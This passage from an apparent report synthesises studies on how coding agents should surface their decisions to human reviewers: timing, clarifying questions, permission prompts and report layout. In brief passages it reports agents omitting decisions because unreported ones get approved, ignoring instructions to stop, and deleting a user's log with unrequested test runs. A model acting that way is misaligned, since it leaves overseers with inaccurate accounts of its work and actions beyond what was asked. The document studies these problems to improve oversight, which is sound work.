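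*Scaling Static Analyses at Facebook* (2019) reports that Facebook's engineers pay more attention to how often people act on a warning, and to which serious bugs the tools are known to have missed, than to the rate of true or false warnings. The paper makes no claims about that rate, which is hard to measure in a large codebase that changes constantly. The engineers also accept more false alarms where a missed bug would do more harm, as with problems that could affect security or privacy. This is the same reasoning as multiplying $p$ by $L$, although Facebook doesn't use a formula.

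The action rate can change greatly while the false-alarm rate stays the same. Facebook first ran its Infer tool every night and assigned the issues it found to developers. The engineers believed fewer than 20% were false alarms, but developers fixed almost none of the 20 to 30 issues they received. When Infer posted the same kind of finding as a comment during code review, developers fixed over 70%. They said the nightly lists had made them switch from other work and often concerned code that wasn't relevant to them. A value for $d(n)$ measured in one setting may therefore be badly wrong in another.

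Google's 10% limit would be a poor rule for choosing which decisions to report. In the payment example, nine out of ten reviewers would leave the resent charges alone, so the item would count as an effective false positive 90% of the time, yet it is the most valuable item in the report. A warning implies that something is wrong, so a developer who finds nothing to fix has wasted some time. An item about a decision only describes a choice the assistant made, and a reviewer who agrees with that choice has used the item as intended. But reviewers who agree with everything for weeks may stop reading carefully, and the static analysis evidence doesn't show how soon that would happen.

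### Predicting what a reviewer would change

The ranking requires an estimate of $p$, the chance that the reviewer would want a decision changed. One possible source is the probability that the model assigns to each token (a short piece of text) it writes. A low probability suggests that the model could easily have written something else.

Vasconcelos, Bansal and colleagues (2023), in *Generation Probabilities Are Not Enough*, tested whether this helps programmers find mistakes. They gave 30 programmers three short Python tasks, each with flawed code written by Codex, an OpenAI model from 2022. Each programmer did one task without highlights, one with highlights on the tokens Codex had given a low probability, and one with highlights on the tokens people were most likely to edit. To find these tokens, the researchers had nine other programmers correct the same code, six per task, and highlighted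 whatever at least four of the six had changed.

| Result | No highlights | Low model probability | Likely edits |
|---|---|---|---|
| Average time, with a limit of 10 minutes | 9.28 | 9.58 | 8.61 |
| Average share of tests passed | 38.3% | 30.0% | 50.0% |
| Characters added | 148.9 | 122.4 | 92.2 |
| Highlighted tokens left unchanged | n/a | 73.9% | 35.3% |
| The same tokens left unchanged without highlights | n/a | 76.8% | 53.5% |

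Highlighting tokens based on the model's probabilities gave no benefit over no highlights. Programmers worked significantly faster when the highlights marked tokens they were likely to edit than when the highlights were based on model probabilities, but only marginally faster than with no highlights. The differences in tests passed weren't significant. Highlighting likely edits also made programmers more willing to change those tokens, and 35.3% of them remained in the code instead of 53.5%.

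Model probabilities were a poor guide to what to highlight because code can get a low probability for harmless reasons. A new variable could have many good names, for example, so any one of them gets a low probability. The highlights marked ordinary words such as "class" and "return" but missed a keyword that doesn't exist in Python. One participant ignored the highlights, saying there were so many that they were "noise". Yet the two methods highlighted almost the same amount of text across the three tasks, 205 characters for model probabilities and 203 for likely edits, so poor selection may be enough to make a report feel too long.

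An assistant's hesitation is therefore an unreliable guide to what to report. It might hesitate between two names for a log message but resend a charge without considering alternatives. Asking the assistant which decisions it was least sure about could have the same problem, although this experiment didn't test that.

The likely-edit highlights were also a best case, because they came from people who had already corrected the same code. A real tool would have to predict edits to code nobody has seen. In *Localized Calibrated Uncertainty in Code Language Models*, Gros and Devanbu (2025) tried to do this for individual lines and tokens. They collected programs written by GPT-4o and a smaller model, and had stronger models make the smallest change that would let each failing program pass its tests. They then trained probes, small predictors that read a model's internal activity, to estimate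 the chance that each line would need editing.

Gros and Devanbu scored the estimates by their squared error:

$$\text{Brier} = \frac{1}{N}\sum_{i=1}^{N}(p_i - o_i)^2 \qquad \text{Skill} = 1 - \frac{\text{Brier}}{q(1-q)}$$

Here $p_i$ is the predicted probability for line $i$, $o_i$ is 1 if the prediction came true and 0 if it didn't, and $q$ is how often it comes true overall. A skill of 0 means the predictions are no better than giving every line the probability $q$, and a perfect predictor scores 1. The probes reached about 0.2, which removes a fifth of the error but leaves most of the uncertainty about any particular line. They used a model far smaller than the ones that wrote the code, so such estimates could take little compute.

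These estimates also measure something different from what a report needs, because the study counted code as matching the user's intent if it passed the tests. The payment client could pass every test and still charge customers twice, so a predictor trained this way might predict that nothing needs editing.

Past reviews would be a better guide to what reviewers want. LookOut learned similarly, from which messages led the user to open the calendar. But Vasconcelos and colleagues warn that records of edits include only the problems that people noticed. If reviewers have overlooked silent decisions for years, a model trained on their reviews will learn that reviewers don't mind such decisions. Its estimate of $p$ would then be too low for the decisions that most need reporting. To avoid this, somebody would have to show reviewers a sample of decisions they had missed and ask which ones they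 would have changed.

### Checking what the assistant leaves out

One objection to selective reporting is that the assistant decides what the reviewer doesn't see. It may leave out a decision because it misjudged the risk, didn't recognise that it was making a choice, or learned in training that unreported decisions get approved more often.

Leaving decisions out of a report could also make reviewers less careful with the rest of the diff. Several of the participants Vasconcelos and colleagues interviewed took a missing highlight as a sign that the code was correct. The cost model leaves out this effect because it assumes that reviewers are as likely to catch an omitted decision with a report as without one.

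The programmers' behaviour gives less cause for concern. With likely edits highlighted, they kept 87.1% of the unhighlighted tokens. The published averages imply that they kept about 87% of those same tokens when nothing was highlighted, so they seem to have edited that code about as often with highlights as without. This is a rough calculation from a small experiment, and the programmers had tests to run. Highlights also couldn't mark missing code. In one task, similar numbers of people in all three conditions passed the tests but overlooked the same unusual case.

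One reply to the objection is to take some choices away from the assistant. *(No) Separation of Concerns* (2026), a paper on the ethics of coding agents, recommends that teams name the types of choices that an agent must not make alone. Teams can apply the same idea to reports by naming categories of decisions that the assistant must always include. A team might list changes to how the program handles money, deletion of users' data, access permissions, new outside libraries and changes to existing tests.

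The cost model supports this for decisions with very large losses. If a mistake would waste 600 minutes, the item is worth reading at almost any value of $p$, so having the assistant estimate $p$ adds little. But the categories must be few and narrow. Each item they force into the report takes attention from the others, and reviewers will soon ignore a category that appears in every report.

Telling an agent about the categories may not be enough. Manhães, in *Your AI agent is making 50 implicit decisions per task*, describes Defer, a tool that sorts an agent's decisions into categories such as data storage and error handling. For each category, the developer chooses whether to confirm decisions first or let the agent decide and challenge its choices afterwards. Manhães says the agent ignores the instruction to stop and decide about half the time. This is one developer's impression of his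 own unfinished tool, and he doesn't explain the figure of 50 in the title. Still, it is a reason to have ordinary software apply the categories where it can. Software can reliably detect a new library or an edited test, but it will miss some deletions because they can be written in many ways.

Another reply is to check a random sample of the decisions the assistant left out. Software could add one omitted decision to every twentieth report, and the reviewer would mark whether they wanted it changed. In the payment example, the extra item would reduce the value of that report by 5.55 minutes, or about 17 seconds per report on average. If reviewers checked 60 such items and objected to none, the team could be about 95% confident that reviewers would object to fewer than 5% of omitted decisions. At 100 reports a week, collecting 60 items would take 12 weeks.

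Sampling works best for catching common mistakes, such as regularly treating altered tests as trivial. It would probably miss a disastrous omission that happens once in a thousand changes, so fixed categories protect better against such rare omissions. A sample from the assistant's own list also can't include decisions the assistant never recognised. To find those, the software could pick a random block of changed code and ask the reviewer whether it contains a decision they should have been told about. This takes longer than reading a prepared item, but it doesn't rely on the assistant to report what it decided.

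## When to report: before, during or after the work

By the time a reviewer reads a ranked list of decisions, the agent has already acted on them. In the payment example, the developer could have ruled out resending charges with one sentence before the agent started. After the run, the same objection means rewriting the retry code and its tests. After release, it means refunding customers. A decision can reach a person at five points:

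| Moment | What the person would see | What they can still prevent | Main cost |
|---|---|---|---|
| Clarifying question | "Does the payment company ignore repeated charges?" | Code built on a wrong guess | The agent waits for an answer |
| Plan for approval | An outline that includes resending charges | The whole design | Reading a plan that may change |
| Permission prompt | A request to run a command | Harm from that command | Frequent interruptions |
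| Live monitoring | Each step as it happens | Further work in the wrong direction | Constant attention |
| Final report | The finished code and its main decisions | Merging and release | Rework |

The first four normally reach only the developer who runs the agent, so the final report has to include whatever the developer and agent decided earlier.

### Clarifying questions

An agent can ask about a gap in a request only if it notices the gap. *Ambig-SWE* (Vijayvargiya, Zhou and colleagues, 2025) tested whether agents notice such gaps, using the 500 bug reports in SWE-bench Verified. A model shortened each report by removing details such as error messages and code samples. Agents received either the full or the short version and could question a simulated user. The next table compares instructions that allowed questions with instructions that called them critical to success.

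| Model | Asked when details were missing: allowed / urged | Asked when nothing was missing: allowed / urged |
|---|---|---|
| Claude Sonnet 4 | 56% / 82% | 8% / 3% |
| Claude Sonnet 3.5 | 19% / 90% | 0% / 36% |
| Claude Haiku 3.5 | 3% / 34% | 0% / 6% |
| DeepSeek-v2 | 69% / 6% | 30% / 4% |
| Llama 3.1 70B | 43% / 94% | 46% / 93% |
| Qwen 3 Coder | 0% / 0% | 0% / 0% |

Only Claude Sonnet 4 asked questions in most of the cases that needed them and few of those that didn't. Urging Llama to ask made it do so in nearly every case, whether or not the report was complete. Telling an agent to ask more can therefore give the developer more work without making the agent any better at judging when to ask.

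In a second experiment, the agents were required to ask questions, and they solved up to 74% more of the shortened problems than they did without asking. Claude Sonnet 4's success rate was 89% of what it had been with the full reports, and Llama's was 54%. These gains may be overstated, because the simulated user was always available and could also name the files that needed changing.

Asking more questions didn't necessarily help. Qwen 3 Coder asked roughly six questions per problem and Claude Sonnet 4 roughly four, yet they obtained similar amounts of information. The Claude Sonnet models explored the code first and asked only about what they couldn't find there. DeepSeek often asked about implementation details that a user was unlikely to know.

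Those models are now old, but newer ones also depend heavily on asking questions. In *SWE-Clar*, Li, Wang and colleagues (2026) built 100 tasks from jobs on Upwork, a freelancing site, that had each paid at least $4,000. An agent received an incomplete request, could question a simulated client without limit, and then built the software alone. The agent passed a task only if its software passed every test.

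| Model | No questions | After questions | Full requirements from the start |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.6 Luna | 6% | 49% | 75% |
| GLM-5.3 Flash | 5% | 39% | 71% |

GPT-6 Astra did best of the nine models that asked questions, passing 67% of the tasks. But the agents stopped asking too soon. In typical conversations, they got full details on only 34% to 54% of the requirements missing from the request, depending on the model. So even an agent that asks good questions will make many decisions on its own, and it will need to report the important ones later.

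### How quickly an answer loses its value

Gulati, Gupta and colleagues (2026), in *Ask Early, Ask Late, Ask Right*, measured what happens when the answer arrives late. They removed one kind of information from each of 84 requests, then supplied it after the agent had used 10%, 30%, 50%, 70% or 90% of the actions it would normally need. They expected the value of an answer at time $t$ to have an upper limit:

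$$\text{VOI}_d(t) \le \text{VOI}_d(0)\,(1 - C_d(t))$$

Here $\text{VOI}_d(0)$ is the value of the missing information $d$ at the start, and $C_d(t)$ is the share of the agent's actions so far that depend on it. If 60% of the work already depends on a wrong guess about $d$, learning $d$ is worth at most 40% of its original value. The formula assumes the agent can't undo what it has done.

The results below are the share of cases in which at least one of three attempts succeeded. MCP-Atlas consists of short tasks that use outside tools, and SWE-Bench Pro consists of repairs to real code.

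| Missing information | Never supplied | Supplied at 10% | At 50% | At 90% |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Goal (MCP-Atlas) | 40% | 78% | 44% | 39% |
| Which data to use (MCP-Atlas) | 33% | 46% | 36% | 25% |
| Goal (SWE-Bench Pro) | 46% | 86% | 67% | 71% |
| Which data to use (SWE-Bench Pro) | 63% | 100% | 79% | 75% |
| Rules to follow (SWE-Bench Pro) | 56% | 81% | 74% | 68% |

On the short tasks, agents that learned the goal halfway through did hardly better than agents that never learned it. On SWE-Bench Pro, even the latest answers were better than no answer, probably because an agent can rewrite code more easily than it can take back an action in another system. These coding results don't support the conclusion in Gulati and colleagues' abstract that an answer after the midpoint is worse than no answer. The samples are small (21 to 31 combinations of model and task for these three rows), so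 the rise from 67% to 71% is probably noise.

Agents wasted more work when answers came late. On SWE-Bench Pro, the average number of actions that a fully informed agent wouldn't have taken rose from 0.7 with the earliest answers to 10.4 with the latest. The agent may still have learned something useful about the code from some of those actions.

Left to themselves, agents asked questions late or not at all. In 300 sessions of simulated office work, GPT-5.2 asked at least one question in 52% of its sessions, on average 43% of the way through. Claude Sonnet 4.5 did so in 23%, about halfway through, and Gemini 3 Flash never asked.

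### Asking in batches

Batching means collecting questions and asking them together, so that the developer stops other work only once. Suppose the developer loses $f$ minutes of concentration to each interruption and takes $q$ minutes to answer each question. Then $n$ separate questions take $n(f + q)$ minutes, while one batch of $n$ questions takes $f + nq$. If $f$ is five and $q$ is one, five questions take 30 minutes when asked separately and 10 when batched.

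Li and colleagues ran the closest test of batching. Two of the models they tested worked on the same 100 tasks in two ways, either asking all their questions before writing code or asking them while coding. GPT-5.6 Luna passed 49% of the tasks when it asked first and 26% when it asked while coding. GLM-5.3 Flash passed 39% and 13%, respectively. Both models also gave worse answers about the requirements when they had asked during coding. Li and colleagues suggest that the models may have confused old assumptions with new information.

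These differences are large, but the two models were among the weakest in the study, and a stronger one might do better with late answers. The test also didn't compare different numbers of questions asked at once. Before coding, the agents could use each answer to choose the next question. A single long questionnaire would lose that advantage. For example, a developer who rules out retries could still face four more questions about them. A few short rounds before coding therefore seem better than one long list, and Aporia's limit of five questions at a time is a reasonable starting point.

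Some questions arise only when the agent reads or runs the code. The agent can save these for a natural pause, such as the end of a subtask, as long as it doesn't build on a guessed answer in the meantime.

### Approving a plan

A plan lets the developer judge several decisions together before any code exists. Developers seem to consider plans seriously rather than approve them automatically. According to Anthropic's *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code* (2026), users reject 39% of the plans that Claude Code presents, but only 3% of its requests to perform individual actions. These are the company's own figures, and they don't show whether users judged the plans correctly.

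A plan can cover only the decisions that the agent foresees, and the agent may depart from the plan later, as in the cattrs task. The final report should therefore list important departures from the approved plan, and the agent should stop and ask before making any that would be hard to undo.

Developers can also approve work in stages. In *Sharp Tools*, Kumar, Bajpai and colleagues (2025) observed 19 Microsoft developers using the Cursor agent on 33 open issues in projects they had previously contributed to. Most of the developers were new to coding agents. Some gave the agent the whole issue at once, while others divided it into subtasks and checked each result before requesting the next.

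| | One-shot | Incremental |
|---|---|---|
| Issues resolved | 38% | 83% |
| Average prompts per issue | 7.0 | 11.0 |

The incremental approach took more effort but succeeded about twice as often. Each check gave the developer a chance to correct a decision before the agent built on it. But participants chose their own strategy, so the difference may partly reflect who chose each strategy and for which issues. One participant said he trusted the agent with self-contained issues and guided it more closely on complicated ones, which would make the incremental approach look worse than it is. People who knew the code well may also have found it easier to divide up the work, which would make the approach look better than it is. The comparison covers fewer than 30 issues, and the agent ran on Claude 3.5 Sonnet, which is now several generations old. Current agents can probably handle larger subtasks.

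### Permission prompts

A permission prompt asks the developer to allow an action, such as running a command, before the agent performs it. Developers approve most of these prompts. Anthropic's *How we built Claude Code auto mode* reports a 93% approval rate in Claude Code, and in August 2026 the company reported 97%.

Anthropic sees a risk of "approval fatigue", in which people stop paying attention to what they approve. A high approval rate alone doesn't prove that this is happening, because if 97 of every 100 requests are harmless, a perfectly careful user will approve 97% of them.

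In a more direct test, Anthropic hired 1,053 professional testers for a coding study and, partway through each session, swapped the command in one permission prompt for a clearly dangerous one. Only 143 testers (13.6%) refused it. The refusal rate was about 17% early in a session but only about 5% after 50 or more prompts. Anthropic's automated check, called auto mode, blocked 89% of the same commands.

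The testers weren't working on their own projects, so they may have been less careful than developers with something to lose. Anthropic also published the results to support replacing most prompts with auto mode, which became the default for many users that month. The decline over a session is consistent with each extra item reducing attention to the rest. But long sessions may differ from short ones in other ways, so the figures don't give a reliable rate for that decline.

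Sandboxing can reduce the number of permission prompts by confining an agent to certain folders and internet addresses. The agent can then run commands inside those limits without asking. Anthropic's *Beyond permission prompts* (2025) reports that sandboxing cut prompts by 84% in the company's internal use. It doesn't report whether staff read the remaining prompts more carefully.

Permission prompts are poorly suited to reporting design decisions because they cover actions rather than choices. A developer might approve a command that runs the payment tests without learning that the client resends charges. In auto mode, edits to files inside the project need no approval, because developers can review them later through version control, which stores earlier versions of the code. That makes sense for protecting the developer's computer, but as a result, the code that could charge customers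 twice never triggers a prompt.

### Watching the agent work

Participants in Kumar and colleagues' study followed the agent live for 84% of their prompts, and for 23% of prompts they did no other checking. Watching helped them understand how the agent had gathered information, and they rarely examined that part afterwards.

Participants seldom intervened, however. They stopped the agent early in only 11% of prompts and returned to an earlier point in the conversation in only 15% of issues. One watched the agent take a wrong approach but let it finish, because "I am scared it will break something". A person who sees a bad decision also needs to know how to interrupt safely. An agent could help by saving its work regularly and marking points where stopping is safe.

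Some damage happens too quickly to stop. While one participant was reading a test log, the agent started new tests without being asked, which deleted the log. Another participant had to abandon an issue after a long series of commands corrupted the project's setup.

Watching the agent constantly also becomes impractical as runs get longer. Digital Watch's *AI agent autonomy rises as users gain trust in Anthropic's Claude Code* describes an analysis by Anthropic in which some users let the agent work for more than 40 minutes at a time. According to a summary posted by CFA UK, new users approved all actions automatically in about 20% of sessions and experienced users in more than 40%, yet the experienced users interrupted the agent more often. They seem to have switched from checking every step to stepping in when something looked wrong. This approach works only for problems visible while the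 agent runs.

### After the work

A final report takes the least attention per decision, because the agent can drop questions that turned out not to matter and describe what it actually built. But changing a design takes the most work at that point. If a reviewer objects to resending charges, the agent may have to add a unique code to each charge, store the code in case the program restarts, and rewrite the tests. The reviewer then has to read the new version.

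Once the code exists, it is also tempting to patch a poor design instead of replacing it. In Kumar and colleagues' study, 52% of the prompts that asked for code changes asked the agent to refine earlier changes, while participants rejected its changes outright only 10% of the time. Refining is often sensible, but one participant warned that it can mean continuing with the agent's mistaken approach.

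A final report may also go unread. After the agent changed code, participants reviewed the diff 67% of the time but its explanation only 31%. The three who had used Cursor before read even fewer explanations. One participant overlooked a link he needed because the agent's response was so long, then searched for it on the web. An agent therefore shouldn't wait until the final report to mention a decision if missing it would cause the developer serious problems.

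### Standing instructions

When the same choice keeps coming up, a team can settle it for future tasks by adding a rule to the instruction file that the agent reads at the start, such as "use the existing network library" or "never resend a charge without a unique code". The agent then doesn't need to ask each time. It can leave routine uses of the rule out of its report, but it should still report any exception.

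Standing instructions need to be narrow. By June 2026, 49.5% of active users of Claude Code's command-line version had created a rule that let it run certain commands without asking. Anthropic found that many of these rules let it run any program in a language such as Python, which in practice permits almost anything. An instruction to "handle errors sensibly" is also too broad, because an agent could take it as permission to discard failed uploads.

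A good time to write an instruction is after a developer has given the same answer several times. The agent could propose the wording and let the developer approve it. Someone also has to remove outdated instructions, since an instruction that suited last year's payment company could do harm after a switch to a new one.

### Matching the moment to the decision

As a rough rule, the harder a decision is to reverse, the earlier the assistant should report it to a person. The evidence supports this rule, but it is a judgement that nobody has tested.

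- If someone could undo the choice in minutes and nothing depends on it, the agent should decide for itself. It can mention the choice in the final report if it matters, and leave out trivial ones such as the wording of a log message.
- If later work will build on the choice, as with a new library or the format of stored data, the agent should raise it in a question or plan before starting. If the choice comes up midway, the agent should ask before building on it and work on unrelated parts while it waits.
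- If an action takes effect immediately and nobody can undo it, such as deleting customers' records, the agent should ask just before acting. Approval of a general plan isn't enough, because the situation may have changed since.

When to report a decision depends on whether people can reverse its effects, and that may be much harder than reversing the edit. For example, a developer can delete code that resends charges in seconds, but once the code is in use, customers may have paid twice. The assistant should report that decision in the plan and again at the top of the final report, where the colleague who approves the change will see it before release.

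## How to lay out the report

A report can contain exactly the right decisions and still go unread, as the agent's explanations often did in Kumar and colleagues' study. Layout can't make anyone read, but it controls what a hurried reviewer sees first and what stays out of the way until they ask for it. The main forms are:

| Form | Seen first | Hidden until asked for | Closest test |
|---|---|---|---|
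| Layered summary | Purpose of the change | Details of each file, session log | One company's figures from its own tool |
| Diff grouped by purpose | One set of connected changes | The other sets | A comparison with seven developers |
| List of decisions | Consequence of each choice | Full reasons, minor decisions | No direct test |
| Diagram | Parts of the program, with the changed ones marked | Features and code inside each part | A randomised study of 16 developers |
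| Evidence | Test result or screenshot | Full output, recordings | No direct test |

### Layered summaries

A layered summary starts with a few sentences about the whole change and lets the reader expand any part for more detail. This fits the model of code review that *CG-Diff* (Gyawali, Hayatpur and Polikarpova, 2026) describes, in which reviewers first get their bearings and learn the reason for the change, then work through the code.

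Agents often leave out the broader explanation that reviewers need first. The developer Simon Willison (2026) quoted the engineer Kenton Varda, who had just stopped his team from using AI to write change descriptions. Varda complained that the descriptions listed details he could easily see in the code but left out the context he needed to understand it.

Meta has built an internal tool, ARCTIC, that tries to supply this explanation. As Maddila, Rashik and colleagues explain in *From Code Review to Code Critique* (2026), it gives the reviewer three things:

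1. **Intent.** A model infers why the developer wanted the change from the conversation with the agent, the agent's plan and any linked documents. "Added a 5-second timeout" is only a summary. The intent might be to stop the program from hanging when an outside service doesn't respond.
2. **Drift.** A model that sees the code but not the agent's description of it lists what the code does. Another model compares this list with the intent and scores the mismatch from 0 to 100.
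3. **Spotlight.** A model picks the few regions of the diff that most need a person's attention and gives a severity level and a reason for each.

The drift step could reveal a silent decision because its list comes from the code instead of the agent's account. But unrequested changes count against the agent's score only if they are risky or clearly out of scope. If the model rates discarding failed uploads as sensible, reviewers will get no warning from the score.

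On 121 AI-generated changes, the inferred intents had an F1 score of 0.86, with a language model judging the matches. F1 combines the share of inferred intents that were right with the share of real intents that the tool found. On 118 changes, the drift scores agreed closely with people's (0.907, where 1 is perfect agreement). When Meta introduced the tool, drift scores reduced the mismatch between request and code by a further 5.76 points (p = 0.026), and 90.2% of the feedback on inferred intents was positive. Meta has also attributed no defects to changes that authors reviewed themselves with the tool. These are the company's own figures, and none measures whether reviewers notice more with ARCTIC than without it. An inferred intent can also be wrong in a way that makes the code look right.

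Meta has better evidence on hiding detail. *AI-Assisted Fixes to Code Review Comments at Scale* (2025) describes a tool that turned reviewers' comments into suggested code. In a randomised trial in October and November 2024, reviews took longer when the tool displayed more suggestions, even if reviewers only looked at them. Engineers said they felt they had to check every suggestion before approving the change. In a second trial, Meta collapsed the suggestions for reviewers, who could still open them, and the slowdown disappeared. The trials didn't test explanations, and these results don't show whether reviewers missed more defects. Still, they suggest that reviewers feel responsible for checking whatever is on screen.

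Willison gave similar advice about text in the title of a November 2026 post, where he told developers to put their "slop PR descriptions" (careless, AI-generated descriptions of pull requests) in a collapsible section. He wrote the description of a security change to his own software by hand, partly to make it more concise. A team could do both by putting a few sentences written by a person at the top and the generated text in a collapsed section below.

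Hiding everything would probably go too far, because reviewers can't ask about decisions they don't know exist. The report needs to show the most important ones from the start. *Rethinking Code Review Workflows with LLM Assistance* (2025) describes how developers at WirelessCar, a Swedish company, tried one AI tool that presented its review immediately and another that waited for questions. They generally preferred the first, though their preference depended on how well they knew the code and how serious the change was. The study doesn't show which version led to better reviews.

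### A diff grouped by purpose

In *Breaking the Alphabet*, 57.6% of the developers surveyed said that alphabetical file order makes reviewers switch context more. A report can instead group the changes by purpose.

CG-Diff, a tool by Gyawali and colleagues, groups changes by call graph, a map of which functions call which. It starts from each changed function that no other changed function calls, then follows the calls forward. In the payment client, it might start with the function that charges a customer, continue to the one that retries the request, and end with the one that records a failure. The reviewer sees these functions together in that order, even if they are in three files. Larger groups come first, and the reviewer can collapse any function or mark it as read.

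This works better for some changes than others. In 39.6% of 7,490 pull requests from popular Python projects, calls connected more than half of the changed functions. In the median pull request, they connected only 30%. Gyawali and colleagues also examined 15 well-connected pull requests by hand and found 110 calls where, in one researcher's judgement, a reader would need to see the called function to understand the one calling it. In 58 of these, the two functions were in different files.

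Seven developers then reviewed one pull request in CG-Diff and another in GitHub. CG-Diff helped them orient themselves before reading closely, and they moved between related functions with less searching and scrolling. The study mainly examined how they moved through the code, and seven people are too few to show whether the layout helps reviewers find defects.

The developers also found that functions appearing in several groups could be disorienting and that changes outside functions were harder to notice. The second problem matters for a report on decisions because a new library often appears in the code as a single import line outside any function. A report that uses this layout should therefore list new libraries separately.

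Calls are also only a rough guide to purpose. The payment client's retries and its altered test serve the same purpose, but a reviewer might want to read the test first. An assistant could use the request and its own plan to group changes by purpose more flexibly. But this grouping would depend on the assistant's judgement, whereas ordinary software can work out a call graph. The assistant might label a change in behaviour as "clean-up", and a reviewer in a hurry would skip it.

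### A list of decisions with alternatives

A list of decisions needs the least interpretation from the reader. Each item can begin with the decision's consequence, followed by the choice, at least one alternative and a link to the code. The full reasons can stay collapsed.

An item is more useful to a reviewer who skims if it gives the possible consequence before the technical explanation. The reviewer might skip "Added automatic retries with a 30-second limit" because it sounds routine, but "Customers could be charged twice" gives them a reason to stop.

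Listing alternatives lets the reviewer judge a choice without having to think of the other options. But an assistant can make almost any choice look good by comparing it with something worse. If the report offers "no retries at all" as the only alternative to resending charges, the reviewer may not think of giving each charge a unique code so that the payment company can ignore repeats. It would help to require the report to include the alternative that a critic would most likely propose.

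Evidence for this form is indirect. Vasconcelos and colleagues tested highlights that only marked places in the code, without giving reasons or alternatives. Willison's *Anti-patterns* recommends comments on specific implementation choices, but as a way to help show that the author has reviewed the code before asking someone else to.

### Diagrams and the Vibe-GUIDE experiment

A diagram can show how the changed parts of a program fit together, which takes several sentences to explain in text, but a large change can make the diagram hard to read. ReviewVis, an earlier tool, drew classes and methods as a network. Developers found it helpful for medium-sized changes, but Gyawali and colleagues note that the network became harder to read as changes grew.

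*Vibe-GUIDE* (Chou, Choudhuri and colleagues, 2026) tested a diagram of a project that updates while a coding agent works. The interface also has a list of files and a chat panel for instructing the agent. The diagram has at most about eight boxes, each representing something the software does, such as "Budget Tracking & Alerts", rather than a file. Labelled arrows show how the boxes relate. Clicking a box opens its features, and clicking an arrow gives a one-sentence explanation of the connection.

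A language model, Claude Sonnet 4.6, draws the graph from the project's files and records which files and functions belong to each box. While the agent reads or edits a file, the matching box blinks. When the agent finishes, the boxes it changed stay highlighted until the next request, and a separate list shows what it added, altered or removed. Developers can also search the graph by asking a question or start a change from one of the boxes.

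Eight of the 16 developers, chosen at random, used the full interface, and the other eight used the same interface without the graph. They were 20 to 30 years old and had two to ten years of programming experience. All 16 used the same agent to add features to Python-Markdown, a tool that converts formatted text into web pages. They had three 15-minute tasks, each with tests and each building on the one before. Anyone who finished early spent the remaining time inspecting the code.

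Participants then took a 23-point comprehension test with their interface still open but the agent switched off. The main outcome was their score on the 16 points about features they had just built. Three runs of Claude Opus 5 marked the answers with no information about who had used the graph. A fourth run settled disagreements, and no person marked the answers independently.

Chou and colleagues compared the groups using Cliff's delta:

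$$\delta = \frac{\#(x_i > y_j) - \#(x_i < y_j)}{n_x n_y}$$

Here each $x_i$ is the score of someone with the graph, each $y_j$ is the score of someone without it, and $n_x$ and $n_y$ are the sizes of the groups. The formula compares every possible pair. It gives +1 if everyone with the graph scored higher and 0 if neither group tended to. The main results were:

| Outcome | Median with graph | Median without | δ (95% confidence interval) |
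|---|---|---|---|
| Understanding of features they built (out of 16) | 6.0 | 5.5 | +0.03 (−0.49 to +0.53) |
| Understanding of a feature they hadn't changed (out of 5) | 2.5 | 0.5 | +0.39 (−0.23 to +0.78) |
| Points for relationships between parts (out of 18) | 7.5 | 4.0 | +0.45 (−0.15 to +0.81) |
| Points for exact locations in the code (out of 5) | 0.5 | 2.0 | −0.45 (−0.80 to +0.12) |
| Minutes on task 1 | 10.1 | 9.5 | +0.14 (−0.44 to +0.64) |
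| Minutes on task 2 | 10.3 | 14.5 | −0.53 (−0.86 to +0.13) |
| Minutes on task 3 | 9.6 | 11.9 | −0.50 (−0.83 to +0.08) |
| Extra minutes on later tasks compared with task 1 | 0.4 | 4.5 | −0.80 (−0.95 to −0.37) |

The graph made no detectable difference to the main outcome. A δ of +0.03 means that, out of 64 pairs, the person with the graph scored higher in only about two more pairs than the person without it. The graph group earned more points for relationships and fewer for locations, as one would expect from a diagram that leaves out the code, but both intervals include zero, so this could be chance. If the difference is real, it is useful, because a forgotten location is easier to find by searching than a forgotten relationship.

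The clearest difference is that people without the graph slowed down on the later tasks, while people with it hardly did. Chou and colleagues suggest that the graph helped participants carry their understanding forward. But they chose this comparison after examining many measures and call it exploratory, and one participant's time for the first task is missing.

All 48 attempts at the tasks passed their tests, but each group earned only 44 of 128 possible points, about a third, on the main comprehension questions. Developers can evidently deliver working code with an agent while understanding little of it, with or without a diagram. Chou and colleagues acknowledge that the tasks made this easy because participants could paste the whole description into the chat.

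People with the graph reported slightly more mental demand (a median of 2.0 against 1.5, on a scale from 0 to 6) and less effort (1.0 against 1.5). They also trusted the agent slightly less (17 out of 20 against 18). The researchers think the graph kept people mentally involved, but they don't claim that lower trust shows more careful thinking. Unfamiliarity with the interface may also have affected these ratings.

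Participants mainly used the graph to browse. In 205 of the 241 recorded actions on it, they opened a box or its details, while they made 43 of their 47 requests to the agent through chat. The graph identified the affected boxes after 19 changes, and participants looked into those boxes after nine of the changes. All eight people with the graph admitted that they had accepted at least some changes without really checking them. Several wanted diffs or independent tests, because the graph shows where the agent made a change but not why it made the change or whether the change works.

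The study looked at people directing their own agent, and Chou and colleagues describe code review only as a possible use of the graph. The whole project also has to fit into one request to the model, and the graph's labels may change the next time someone opens the project. A model decides what each box represents, so the graph can be wrong.

A small diagram of the change seems more practical for a reviewer than a map of the project. In the payment example, the diagram could show a charge going to the payment company, the reply getting lost, and the client sending the charge again, so the reviewer would quickly see the possible double charge. A one-file bug fix doesn't need a diagram.

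### Evidence the reviewer can check

A test result or screenshot lets the reviewer judge the change without relying on the assistant's description. Wang and colleagues recommend visual previews and interactive summaries, especially for people with little programming experience. These people tend to rely on explanations and visible results, while experienced developers more often want to inspect the code. Willison suggests notes on manual testing, screenshots or a video of the feature working. He also wants small pull requests that explain the higher-level goal and link to the relevant issue or specification.

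Some products already attach evidence of this kind. Google says its coding tool Antigravity produces "artifacts" such as plans, screenshots and browser recordings. OpenAI says Codex links its account of a task to terminal logs and test output. These are the companies' own descriptions, and they don't show that the features help reviewers catch more problems.

The evidence has to fit the decision. A screenshot quickly shows whether a button is in the right place, but a screenshot of a successful payment doesn't show what happens when the reply gets lost. A statement that all tests pass has the same weakness, particularly if the agent wrote the tests. The report should put the test result beside the most important case the tests don't cover, and link to the full output.

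### When a good summary makes reviewers check less

A clear summary saves time partly because the reader stops looking for what it already provides, which is a problem when the summary is wrong or incomplete. *Non-programmers Assessing AI-Generated Code* (2025) cites research in which explanations made people rely more on an AI's recommendations even when the explanations were incorrect. Little research examines this effect in code review. *Evaluating the Impact of Explainable AI on Trust in AI-Assisted Code Review* (2026) notes a lack of work on making AI-generated reviews more transparent.

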